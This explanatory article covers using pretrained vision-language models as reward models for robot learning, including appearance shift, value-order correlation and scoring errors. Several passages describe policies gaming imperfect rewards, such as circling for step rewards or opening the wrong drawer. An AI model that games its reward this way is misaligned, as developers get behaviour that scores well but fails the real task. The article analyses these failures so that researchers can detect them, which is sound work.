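# Pretrained Vision-Language Models as Robot Reward Models in Unfamiliar Visual Environments

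## How a pretrained model scores a robot's behaviour

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network trained on images or video paired with text. It can score how well a picture matches a sentence or answer questions about a scene. Robotics researchers use VLMs as reward models. The VLM receives camera images of the robot and a description of the task, and its output becomes the reward from which the robot learns. One pretrained model may serve many tasks, with a sentence describing each task instead of a hand-written reward formula. However, the model was trained mostly on internet pictures, and a simulator or a robot workshop may resemble few of them. Developers can fine-tune the model, which means training some or all of its weights further on new data. They can also keep it frozen, with its weights unchanged, and change something easier to modify, such as the simulator's textures or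 the wording of the task. The better choice depends on how the model produces the score and what has gone wrong with it.

### Why robot learning needs a reward

In reinforcement learning a robot learns by trial. At each time step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, the reward. The rule by which it chooses its actions, usually a neural network, is its policy. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over one attempt, or episode:

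G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward is the algorithm's only information about what the task is.

The simplest choice is a sparse task reward, which is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. It is hard to get wrong, but it gives the algorithm little information. A robot that starts with random movements may never close the drawer, in which case every attempt earns 0, even if the arm came near the handle. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward given only at the end also fails to distinguish an action that advances the task from one that undoes earlier progress.

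Designers therefore write denser rewards by hand. A reward for putting a bowl on a plate might combine the distance between the two with a bonus once the bowl rests on the plate and the gripper is open. Such a formula needs quantities that a camera does not directly supply. For lifting an object, *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that a useful reward would be proportional to the object's height above the ground. A simulator already stores that height, but in a workshop somebody has to install a way to measure it.

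The terms of the formula then need weights, which designers mostly find by guesswork. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight self-driving publications whose authors described how they had designed their rewards. In every case, they had tuned the rewards by trial and error until the policy looked satisfactory. A small misjudgment can ruin the result. In a grid-world experiment in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model wrote a function that gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles to collect these rewards, and solved the task about 5% of the time.

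A person could watch and grade every attempt instead, but reinforcement learning may need many thousands of grades. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed roughly 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found the same trade-off across all of them. The easier a verdict is to obtain, and the earlier and more often it comes, the less a high score shows about whether the robot did the task. Scores from pretrained models are relatively easy to obtain. These models can give frequent scores on almost any task that a sentence can describe, but the scores are only as good as the model's interpretation of scenes that were not in its training data.

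### Similarity between a picture and a sentence

CLIP, the model behind much of the early work, learned by contrastive pretraining. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks together, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. A batch of N image-text pairs gives N × N ways to match an image with a text, of which N are correct. Training raises the similarity between the embeddings of the correct pairs and lowers it for all the others. Each batch held 32,768 pairs and so supplied more than a billion wrong matches. After training, an image and a sentence that describes it have embeddings that point in similar directions. Nothing in the training is specific to robots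 or to measuring progress on a task.

The step from there to a reward is short. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, take the embedding g of a task description, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and the embedding v of the current camera image. The reward in state s is the cosine of the angle between them:

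R(s) = (g · v) / (‖g‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. Dividing by the product of their lengths as vectors means that only their directions affect the result, which lies between −1 and 1. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers each, a description at (3, 4) and an image at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while the same description and an image at (4, −3) would score 0. This use is zero-shot, meaning that the model has had no example of the task or the environment. It also takes little computation, since the text needs encoding only once and each new image takes one pass through the image network.

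A single image doesn't show motion, so a half-open drawer looks the same whether the robot is opening or closing it. A video-language model can represent the difference because it takes a sequence of frames. Sontakke and colleagues used one in their method, RoboCLIP, which gives a reward only at the end of the episode. The reward is the dot product of the task embedding and the embedding of the robot's video, without dividing by their lengths. The task embedding can come from a sentence or from a video of somebody performing the task.

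### Progress judgments from a generative model

A generative VLM answers prompts in text, so a designer can ask it directly whether a task is done or how much of it is complete. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) gave a frozen Gemini model 30 frames of a robot video with a description of the task, and had it output a completion percentage for each frame. The method failed when the frames were in their natural order, because the model tended to return steadily rising percentages for every video, good or bad. They then shuffled the frames, keeping only the first in place as an anchor because many videos look just as plausible in reverse. Steadily rising percentages no longer fit the shuffled frames, which leaves the content of the frames as the main clue to their original order.

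The score need not come from the words of the answer. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that many open models follow a video well enough but are poor at writing down numbers. Their prompt contains the video up to time t and the statement that it shows a robot completing the task, and calls for a decision on whether the statement is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer "True":

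r(t) = log p("True" | frames 1 to t, task description)

A probability of 0.02 early in the video gives a log-probability of about −3.9, and 0.6 near the end gives about −0.5. To draw a progress curve, Chen and colleagues rescale these values so that the lowest in the episode becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This requires the finished episode, so the rescaled values cannot serve as a reward while the episode is running. Rescaling also discards the absolute level, which helps to tell a success from a failure.

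Other generative judges return a yes or no, a grade, or a preference between two videos. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods by what their output estimates: whether the task is done, how far along it is, which of two executions is better, what time or return remains, or several of these at once. These differences matter when the output is used. Choosing the best of ten recorded attempts requires only a correct ranking, but a reward for reinforcement learning must meet a stricter standard, because the policy is optimised against it and will drift towards whatever behaviour the model overrates.

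### Appearance shift and three other sources of error

An appearance shift is a change in how a scene looks, such as different textures, lighting, rendering, background or camera position, that leaves the task unchanged. For example, an image of a closed drawer from a simulator with flat grey surfaces and a photograph of a closed wooden drawer show the same task state, but may have quite different embeddings.

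Domain alignment is the degree to which a model's scores in a given environment rank behaviour by how well it accomplishes the task. For example, a well-aligned model gives its highest score to a video of the robot closing a drawer, a lower score to one where it closes the drawer halfway, and the lowest to one where it never touches the drawer. If a new background lowers all three scores by the same amount, the alignment is unchanged because their order stays the same. The term comes from Sontakke and colleagues, who wrote that a text description can serve as a reward only where the pretrained model and the look of the environment are aligned. "Fine-tuning for domain alignment" means training the model to increase this alignment.

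Poor alignment has causes besides appearance, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The robot's body may be unfamiliar to the model. The video model in RoboCLIP learned from clips of people doing everyday activities, none of which showed robot manipulation. A two-fingered gripper approaches and holds a cup differently from a hand, even in good lighting. Models trained on robots can also have this problem. According to Chen and colleagues, the performance of RoboReward, a robot-trained model, differs clearly across robot bodies and camera views.

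The instruction may be ambiguous. "Close the drawer" doesn't specify which drawer is meant or whether slamming it is acceptable. Rocamonde and colleagues warn that the reward will be wrong whenever the instruction leaves out part of what the person intends, and that this is more likely for complex tasks. Even a model that interpreted every image correctly would have this problem. A more precise instruction, a goal image or a demonstration can resolve the ambiguity.

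Finally, the model may miss small visual details that determine whether the robot has succeeded. Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid that learned to kneel but never to cross its arms. They conjecture that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing. Ma and colleagues found the same problem in real rooms, where their overhead camera did not show progress clearly enough on two tasks, opening a drawer and removing gears. Weighting the training data by the model's scores made the policies worse, and successes on the drawer task fell from six in ten to four in ten.

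These causes can overlap. Moving a camera changes how the scene looks and can also hide the detail needed to judge the behaviour. A developer can still often separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. If re-rendering the same recorded motion with new textures changes its ranking, the cause is appearance. The instruction is the cause if rewording it is the only change that restores the order.

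### Value-order correlation and its weakness

Many researchers use value-order correlation (VOC), introduced by Ma and colleagues, to compare models without training a policy for each. VOC is the rank correlation between a model's scores and the time order of the frames in a successful execution. The reasoning is that a competent robot gets steadily closer to the goal, so later frames should score higher. VOC ranges from −1 (fully reversed order) to 1 (perfect order).

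Suppose a model gives the five frames of a successful video the scores 0.10, 0.30, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90. From lowest to highest, their ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5, against a time order of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The second and third frames are each off by one place, so the squared differences d² add up to 2. For n frames without ties the rank correlation is

VOC = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9

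This measure depends only on the order of the scores, so scores of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14 would result in a perfect 1, even though they barely rise from the start of the task to its end.

On a successful execution, time and progress rise together, so a score that merely rises with time gets as high a VOC as one that tracks the task. Liang and colleagues tested this with a control that ignores the video and reports elapsed time. It reached a VOC of 1.000, above all the real evaluators they tested. If the robot sets a cup on a shelf in the third frame and knocks it off in the fourth, a correct score falls while elapsed time keeps rising. The usual calculation doesn't reveal this difference because it leaves out such videos. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), for instance, computes VOC only on clean successes and needs other measures for retries and failures.

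Real models do take this shortcut. When Ma and colleagues left the frames unshuffled, VOC went up, and its distribution was much the same for failed attempts as for successful ones. Chen and colleagues caution that VOC tests temporal order and cannot show that a model has used the instruction. VOC is somewhat more informative for a model that scores each frame separately, because the model gets no information about frame order. Even then, if the goal is an image of the finished scene, frames tend to look more like that image as the video goes on, and this resemblance alone can raise VOC.

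A low VOC on successful videos from the robot's own environment is therefore a reasonable sign of poor domain alignment, at least for tasks with one natural order of steps, unlike wiping or stirring. A high VOC is much weaker evidence of good alignment. Better tests include executions in which progress does not rise steadily with time. *RoboValue* (2026) includes cases where a robot makes an error and carries on without correcting it, recovers from an error, or repeats an action, so that similar scenes appear at different stages of the task. VOC figures from different papers may not be directly comparable, because Liang and colleagues use ordinary linear correlation instead of rank correlation.

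### From frozen scores to models trained on robot data

The surveys of 2026 describe a field that first used existing models and later began to build its own. Liang and colleagues place three similarity methods at the start: ZSRM from 2022, then RoboCLIP and the CLIP rewards of Rocamonde and colleagues, both from 2023. The last two kept their models frozen. ZSRM was a partial exception because, as Rocamonde and colleagues note, it used a CLIP image network fine-tuned on a purpose-built robotics dataset. Frozen generative models followed, used first to judge which of two images showed the better state and then to estimate progress.

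More recent models, such as Robo-Dopamine, RoboReward and Robometer, learned from large collections of robot recordings. Robometer's training set holds more than a million trajectories from 21 robot platforms, including failed and clumsy attempts as well as successes. Zhang and colleagues explain the change by arguing that a frozen model's score is closer to a general sense of what the words mean than to a calibrated measure of progress, and often needs rescaling, thresholds or careful prompting before it can act as a reward. Another reason is that developers can check a model trained on a robot's data against real outcomes on that robot. Wan and colleagues observe that a model with only its pretraining has to transfer to new bodies and tasks before any such comparison exists.

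Researchers still use frozen models. On Chen and colleagues' collection of real manipulation tasks, changing the prompt and reading the probability of "True" instead of a written percentage raised one open model's VOC from 0.32 to 0.94 without any training. This gain is in ordering frames, and the caveats above about VOC apply to it.

Training on robot data does not by itself stop a model from scoring frames by elapsed time instead of task progress. Most large robot collections consist of successful demonstrations, and the easiest way to label a frame is by its position in time. Developers add artificial failures by playing videos backwards, cutting them short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. Liang and colleagues object that reversed videos teach the model to give backward motion low scores, whereas real failures, such as a cup slipping from a gripper, happen forwards in time.

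## Why an unfamiliar appearance makes the score unreliable

Contrastive training shapes CLIP's image network only through the pictures in its batches. After training on thousands of captioned photographs of drawers, the network can embed new ones sensibly. If the internet holds few pictures of flat grey drawers in physics simulators, training does little to determine where their embeddings lie. The network still produces an embedding for such a picture, but how that embedding changes as the simulated drawer closes depends on features learned from other kinds of pictures. A change of lighting or camera may affect the embedding more than closing the drawer does.

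### How appearance enters the embedding

Internet captions often mention that a picture is a sketch or a painting, but seldom that a drawer is 60% closed. Features that capture style therefore help the network match images to captions, while features that capture small steps of progress probably help much less. *UMFC* (2024), a method for correcting CLIP on unusual kinds of picture, reports that CLIP's image network represents a picture's style more strongly than the category of the object in it. CLIP correctly classified 83.0% of photographs but only 14.2% of quick line doodles covering the same object categories. On the doodles it heavily favoured the categories "line" and "squiggle", and on paintings it favoured "paintcan" and "paintbrush".

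The camera can have a similar effect in robot scenes. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) took images of five tasks from three viewpoints in Meta-World, a simulator of a robot arm at a table. In a two-dimensional plot of their CLIP embeddings, the images grouped by viewpoint instead of by task. Such plots can exaggerate groups, but after Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the image network on 500 pictures from several viewpoints, the images grouped by task. Before fine-tuning, the CLIP reward also fluctuated during an expert's button press, and often fell as the arm approached the button.

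A change of appearance can shrink the gap between the scores for success and failure even when the task stays the same. Suppose that a description has the embedding (1, 0, 0), an image of success has (0.8, 0.6, 0) and an image of failure has (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their cosine scores are 0.8 and 0.6. Now suppose that a new rendering style adds 2 to the third number of both images. Both image embeddings then have a length of about 2.24, and the scores fall to 0.36 and 0.27. The success still ranks higher, but the gap has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.09. In a real network, a new style can also change how the network responds to details that matter for the task, such as the position of a drawer, and the failure may then score higher than the success.

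Part of the shift in real embeddings behaves like a shared displacement. In *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models*, Seol, Shin and colleagues (2026) estimated this displacement from unlabelled images of the new kind and subtracted it from each embedding. This raised a frozen CLIP model's average accuracy over ten datasets from 64.6% to 67.0%. Also correcting the model's general preference for certain categories raised it to 68.7%. On sketches of everyday objects, the full method raised accuracy from 48.2% to 52.1%, still 18 points below its accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same categories. Sketches may be harder for any model, so the remaining gap may not all be displacement that the method missed.

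Classification accuracy is only an indirect measure of reward quality. A classifier compares one image with many sentences, so a shift in the image's embedding that favours "squiggle" over "dog" can change its answer. A reward model instead scores many images against the same sentence, so a shift that all the images share moves their scores together and may leave their order intact. The accuracy figures show that appearance has a large effect on embeddings, but whether this harms a robot depends on how the effect varies between states.

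### Whether broad training data prevents the problem

CLIP classified sketches and other unusual pictures much better than earlier models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. If this robustness came from a general feature of its training method, a simulator's appearance might matter little. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang et al., 2022) tested the possible causes separately. The number of images, the use of language and the contrastive loss explained little or nothing. Replacing ImageNet with YFCC, a collection of images from the photo site Flickr, substantially changed the models' robustness.

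This left open which property of the data mattered. CLIP might have been accurate because it had trained on near-copies of the test images. To test this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP without the images that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's own images did, and it lost little accuracy (*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, 2023). At the time, this looked like evidence that CLIP could handle kinds of images absent from its training data.

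Their next study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), undermined that interpretation. It found that the pruned training set still contained about 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions in the same styles as the test pictures, though not copies of them. The researchers then trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions and used it to build a training set of 57 million natural images. CLIP trained on this set classified 17.8% of renditions correctly in cleaned test sets, against 39.6% for a model trained on an equally large random sample of web images. The two models did about equally well on photographs, at 39.7% and 37.0%. Replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions raised accuracy on renditions to 40.8%.

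Models trained without renditions were only about 0.4 times as accurate as the comparison models on most rendition tests, and adding photographs did not close this gap across training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. However, models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled high-quality computer renders with fine texture as natural images, and pictures with flat or simplified textures as renditions. By this rule, images from a simulator with plain coloured surfaces would be renditions. CLIP's usual kind of training data includes such pictures, since renditions made up roughly 8 to 14% of the web collection in this study. Unfamiliarity is therefore a matter of degree, and a developer cannot judge it by whether a scene is simulated or real.

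Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, controlled the mix of styles in the training data more finely. A model trained almost entirely on photographs classified 19.5% of sketches correctly. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. A model whose training also included sketches of the tested categories reached 44.3%. Training on more styles thus improved accuracy on an unseen style, but less than also including examples of that style. Even the diverse mixtures failed on quick doodles.

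Partial exposure could also do slight harm. When the diverse training set included sketches of some object categories and the test used sketches of others, accuracy was 28.1%, lower than when the training set had no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model associated the sketch style with the categories it had seen in that style. Training instead on sketches of categories that were not possible answers in the test raised accuracy to 36.9%. If the same holds for robot data, fine-tuning a model on a few behaviours in one simulator could bias it towards those behaviours in every image from that simulator.

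Training on web-scale data has also changed which images are unfamiliar to a model. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that the distortions in an older robustness test already occur in such data, so it replaces them with six artificial ones that rarely do. Good results on familiar distortions are therefore weak evidence that a model can handle a rendering style missing from its training data.

Generative VLMs have a related weakness. Many of them connect a pretrained image network to a pretrained language model through a small adapter. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes experiments that omitted certain concepts, such as zebras, from the paired images and text used to train the combined model. The resulting models failed to detect these concepts, even when the image network and the language model had each learned them separately. The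 experiments withheld concepts rather than visual styles, so they are more relevant to an unfamiliar gripper than to unfamiliar lighting.

None of these studies measured robot progress, but they give good evidence that a model is less reliable on images unlike those in its training data, and that a large amount of training data does not prevent this on its own. They don't show how much this would affect a particular reward, which depends on the kind of error that results.

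### Errors that change what the robot learns

A constant offset is usually harmless. If a new background adds c to the score at every step, an episode of T steps gains

c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)).

When all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount, and the best policy stays the same.

This no longer holds if episodes can end early. Suppose the limit is 200 steps, success ends an episode at step 50, and the offset c is 0.1 per step. Without discounting, the offset adds 5 to the successful episode and 20 to a failed episode that runs to the limit. The robot may then get more reward by hovering near the goal than by finishing the task. A negative offset favours short episodes, including those that end because the robot has fallen over.

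Even when the scene does not change, a policy can collect small positive scores instead of completing the task. Zhou and colleagues observed this problem and found that irrelevant actions often earn such scores. To address it, they estimated the usual background score from the first 10,000 steps and suppressed rewards below a threshold based on that estimate.

Offsets also matter when the score determines when an episode ends. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published training recipe for Robometer ends an episode once the model's predicted probability of success passes 0.6. If an unfamiliar background raised every prediction by 0.1, a frame that should score 0.55 would score 0.65 and end the episode as a success. The robot would then learn from attempts that stopped too soon, even though the order of the frames would be unchanged.

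A smaller gap between the scores for success and failure is more harmful. The learning algorithm has to detect that gap amid other variation in the score, and as the gap shrinks, errors of the same size more often make a failure score higher than a success.

Errors that vary with the robot's position can be even worse, because the robot controls its position. For example, if a bright patch of table lowers the score, the robot could earn a reward by covering the patch with its gripper at any point in the episode, whether or not the gripper had touched the drawer.

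In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tracked the movements of a simulated arm trained with a VLM reward. In a door-opening task, the arm moved to where the gripper should be after opening the door, but never touched the handle. It got stuck in a corner and never succeeded during training. In a window-closing task, it approached the window but again did not touch the handle. Fu and colleagues attribute such inaccurate rewards mainly to the difference between the VLM's training data and the robot's environment. Their experiment does not isolate that cause, because a VLM might also fail to detect whether the gripper is touching the handle in a realistic scene.

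Rating a failure too high appears to do more harm than rating a success too low. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared simulated reward models with each kind of error in navigation and game environments, and the final score fell further when the model overrated failures. Overrating a failure draws the policy towards the wrong behaviour, while underrating a success withholds guidance. In the same study, agents with VLM rewards often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring new situations. The VLMs had been fine-tuned on expert behaviour from these environments, so unfamiliar appearance is unlikely to fully explain the agents' poor results.

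### A numerical example

Suppose success scores on average 0.030 higher than failure in a familiar scene, but only 0.003 higher in an unfamiliar one. In both scenes, each state's score also includes a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The same image always gets the same score, so returning to a state does not average out its error.

For a randomly chosen success and failure, the difference between their errors has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √2, or about 0.014. The success scores higher in about 98% of such pairs in the familiar scene but in only 58% in the unfamiliar scene, compared with 50% for guessing.

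A robot in training visits many more than two states, and the highest error among them grows with their number:

| Failing states tried | Expected highest error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 |

After the learner has visited 1,000 failing states, the largest overestimate among their scores is expected to be about 0.032. In the unfamiliar scene, that is more than ten times the gap between success and failure, and a single success would outscore all 1,000 failures in only about one trial in 400. In the familiar scene, the overestimate is about as large as the gap, and a single success would outscore all the failures in about 41% of trials.

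So a long search can make the score unreliable even in the familiar scene. Halving the noise would reduce the highest error to 0.016, which is well below the gap of 0.030 but still about five times the gap of 0.003. Multiplying the reward by ten would not help, because it would increase the gap and the errors by the same factor.

The calculation assumes that the 1,000 errors are independent. Neighbouring camera images look alike and tend to share errors, so 1,000 consecutive frames give far fewer than 1,000 independent chances of a large error. But shared errors also create regions of overrated states, which a learning algorithm can find more easily than a single overrated frame.

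### How a learner exploits reward errors

Reinforcement learning repeats actions that earned more than expected, so the policy visits overrated states more often and gathers more experience around them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect reward in a way that leads to poor performance under the true one. An imperfect reward is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the true return. The paper proves that if the policy can be any rule for choosing actions, including random ones, an imperfect reward is unhackable only when either it or the true reward is constant. Even an accurate VLM cannot guarantee an unhackable reward, so the practical question is which errors a particular learner will reach.

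Luo and colleagues derived a rule for this in the common case where training penalises departures from the initial policy. If an execution τ has probability π₀(τ) before training and reward r(τ), its probability under the best penalised policy is proportional to

π₀(τ) × e^(r(τ)/β),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. When optimisation is weak, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average over all the executions that it can replace. It does not need to outscore success.

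In one test, a robot had to open the middle of several drawers. Before training, 17.2% of attempts succeeded and 14.1% opened the wrong drawer. The reward model Robometer gave successful attempts an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all attempts. Training with this reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. With a reward computed from the simulator's record of the task, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate hardly changed. On a real arm, the wrong-drawer rate also rose, from 8.3% to 24.2%, after training with Robometer in simulation.

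The cause here was confusion about which drawer the instruction meant, not an appearance shift, but the formula applies to any overrated failure and shows how each kind of scoring error affects the policy. In a simplified version, every success scores 0.64, every wrong-drawer failure 0.61 and every other failure 0.18, which keeps the overall average at 0.32. With β = 1, the formula raises the probability of success from 17% to 23% and that of a wrong-drawer failure from 14% to 18%. Adding 0.2 to every score changes nothing, because it multiplies every probability by the same factor, which cancels. Dividing all the scores by ten cuts the gain in successes to about half a percentage point. If the errors do not shrink along with the scores, they account for more of what the policy learns.

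Reward models are commonly tested on all types of failure together, which can hide poor performance on one type. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure with a probability of 0.85, but this fell to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, when only wrong-drawer failures were counted. The overall figure was higher because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

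The remedy was to check the scores on the robot's own failures before training. Developers run the initial policy, label what happened in each attempt, and compare the average score of each type of failure with the average score of the attempts it can replace. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It correctly predicted the outcome in all nine studies by Luo and colleagues, and seven of those predictions came before training. The same check would suit an unfamiliar workshop because it uses the robot's own images and detects overrated failures without requiring developers to know why they are overrated.

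Wan and colleagues note that few robotics studies have examined how long a policy can train against a learned score before the score stops tracking performance on the task. Most reports that a model resists reward hacking come from that model's developers.

### The same execution under different cameras and lighting

To isolate the effect of appearance, an experimenter can score the same execution twice and change only how it looks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, did this with their reward model DiTaR and three others. (Rocamonde and colleagues changed the textures around a simulated humanoid, and the developers of RARM, which measures progress against a reference execution, ran a perturbation test of their own.)

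DiTaR is a two-stage method for separating task information from the rest of the image. A frozen network first compresses a five-frame clip into an earlier and a later part. In stage one, a small encoder and a decoder learn to reconstruct the later part from the earlier part and the task instruction. Because the instruction already conveys the task, this training encourages the encoder to use its limited capacity for other visual information. In stage two, Li and colleagues freeze the encoder and decoder, withhold the instruction from the decoder, and train a new encoder to extract the missing information from the video. The new encoder's output serves as the task-relevant representation, although the procedure does not guarantee a perfect separation.

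Another network learns to predict this representation from the preceding frames and the instruction. If e(t) is its squared prediction error at time t, the reward is

r(t) = exp(−e(t)) − exp(−e(t−4)).

For example, if the error e falls from 0.5 to 0.3 over four steps, the reward is the increase in exp(−e), which is about 0.74 − 0.61 = 0.13. The robot earns a positive reward when its behaviour becomes more like the executions in the training videos. Taking a difference also cancels any constant offset in exp(−e).

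Among the comparison models, VIPER rewards behaviour to which a video-prediction model assigns high probability, and Diffusion Reward uses the uncertainty of a video-generating model. ReWiND estimates progress from video and an instruction, using general pretrained image features. None of them is a large general-purpose VLM, and Liang and colleagues class VIPER and Diffusion Reward as evaluators without foundation models. Li and colleagues trained all three on expert videos of the tasks, so the altered scenes, unlike the clean ones, were unfamiliar.

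The table shows the size of the change in average reward as a percentage of the reward for the unaltered execution. "Yaw" here means a synthetic sideways turn of the camera, and ManiSkill is another robot simulator.

| Change in appearance | DiTaR | ReWiND | VIPER | Diffusion Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, camera moved | 24.3 | 59.5 | 44.6 | 42.8 |
| Meta-World, 8° yaw | 28.3 | 55.0 | 40.9 | 44.7 |
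| Meta-World, heavy lighting change | 19.4 | 30.1 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| Meta-World, 1.25× zoom (one execution) | 1.4 | 42.2 | 314.1 | 33.5 |
| Real robot, camera moved | 4.2 | 60.8 | 10.2 | 32.3 |
| Real robot, 8° yaw | 4.3 | 30.0 | 16.1 | 34.7 |
| Real robot, heavy lighting change | 1.6 | 10.2 | 29.5 | 21.0 |
| ManiSkill, second camera | 3.2 | 18.5 | – | – |

DiTaR's reward changed least in every row. In ManiSkill, Li and colleagues also turned the camera by 4° to 32°, and ReWiND's reward changed 3.8 to 10.7 times as much as DiTaR's. At the two largest angles, DiTaR's reward changed less than ReWiND's in every video.

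These percentages measure stability, not domain alignment, which depends only on the order of the scores. In the zoom example, ReWiND's reward was 42.2% lower on average but still rose during the execution. Percentages can also mislead when the original average is close to zero, because even a small absolute change produces a large percentage. VIPER's 314.1% comes from a single execution and deserves particular caution. Li and colleagues did not report whether the changes in appearance reversed the order of successes and failures.

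The cause of DiTaR's stability is also uncertain. It was trained on a mixture of videos, 95% of them from three collections of real robot recordings, whereas the other models were trained on expert videos of the test tasks. The wider range of robots and camera positions may explain some of its stability. Replacing its two-stage encoder with an ordinary one lowered the success rate of the resulting policies in Meta-World from 94.3% to 67.2%, which suggests that the two-stage design helps. But that comparison used unaltered scenes, so it does not show how much the encoder contributed to stability under new cameras and lighting.

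Li and colleagues also disturbed the execution, because a reward that never changed would pass every test of stability. They shuffled short sections of the Meta-World videos, which put the task's steps in the wrong order. This lowered DiTaR's average reward by 28.9%, about the same as the 28.3% change from turning the camera by 8°. Shuffling lowered ReWiND's reward by 15.9%, while the camera turn changed it by 55.0%, over three times as much. The comparison is rough because the shuffling figures include the direction of each change, while the camera figures give only its size.

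## RoboCLIP in two simulated kitchens and workshops

RoboCLIP was an early attempt to work around poor domain alignment without fine-tuning the pretrained model. Sontakke and colleagues tried it in two simulators. In Meta-World, they judged the model well aligned and described the tasks in words. In Franka Kitchen, where an arm moves a kettle and opens cabinets, they judged alignment poor and used a video of one successful execution instead. They ruled out fine-tuning because vision-language models often have billions of parameters, although the one they used is far smaller.

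### A video model trained on YouTube narration

The video half of the model is S3D, which Xie, Sun and colleagues introduced in *Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning* (2017). Its filters cover a patch of the picture across several neighbouring frames, so they can respond to movement. Xie and colleagues split each filter into one that works within a frame and one that works across frames. This cut the network from 12.1 million to 8.8 million weights and slightly improved its accuracy at classifying videos.

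In *End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos*, Miech, Laptev and colleagues (2019) trained S3D together with a text network on HowTo100M, a collection of more than 100 million short clips from instructional YouTube videos, paired with automatic transcripts. Each training clip has 32 frames covering 3.2 seconds, with at most 16 words of transcript. By an earlier estimate, about half the pairs do not match, because people often describe a step before or after doing it.

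To cope with this, Miech and colleagues gave each clip several candidate narrations from nearby moments in the same video. Training raises

log [P / (P + N)],

where P is the sum of e^(video embedding · text embedding) over the candidate pairs, and N is the same sum over mismatched pairs. One good match is enough to make P large. If one candidate has a dot product of 5 and four others have 0, the good match contributes about 148 to P and the other four contribute 4 in total.

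The model's text network processes each word separately and keeps only the largest value of each feature across the words, so it ignores word order. "Put the cup on the plate" and "put the plate on the cup" get the same embedding. The video network averages its final features over four points in time and a 6 × 6 grid of positions in the picture. Contact between a gripper and a button occupies a small part of that grid, so it may change the embedding very little.

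### One score per episode

Sontakke and colleagues record an episode of 128 steps, reduce it to the 32 frames that S3D expects, and crop the frames. The reward at the end of the episode is

r = z^d · z^v,

where z^d is the embedding of the sentence or demonstration video and z^v is that of the episode. They train the policy with PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

Every episode has the same length and receives one score, so a constant offset from an unfamiliar background does not change how episodes rank. Unlike a sparse task reward, the score differs between failed episodes, so an arm that approaches the drawer can score higher than one that moves aimlessly. But like any reward given only at the end, it does not identify which of the 128 actions helped.

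The dot product suits S3D because S3D was trained with it, but it depends on the length of the embeddings as well as their direction. With a task embedding of (3, 4), a video embedded at (4, 3) scores 24 and one at (8, 6) scores 48, although the two video embeddings point in the same direction. A policy could therefore raise its reward by producing videos with longer embeddings, even if they don't match the task any better.

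### The alignment test on Meta-World

Sontakke and colleagues checked whether the model suited Meta-World by collecting ten videos per task, ranging from poor to good according to the simulator's own reward. They compared each task's videos with the descriptions of all the tasks and arranged the results in a grid called a confusion matrix. The published grid covers closing a green drawer, opening it, pushing a red button and turning a faucet. Values were higher when the video and description came from the same task, and they concluded that Meta-World was well aligned.

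The paper describes these values in two ways, and how much they prove depends on which is correct. The main text defines each value as the correlation between RoboCLIP's reward and the true reward across a task's videos, but the caption defines it as the similarity between the embeddings of the videos and the descriptions.

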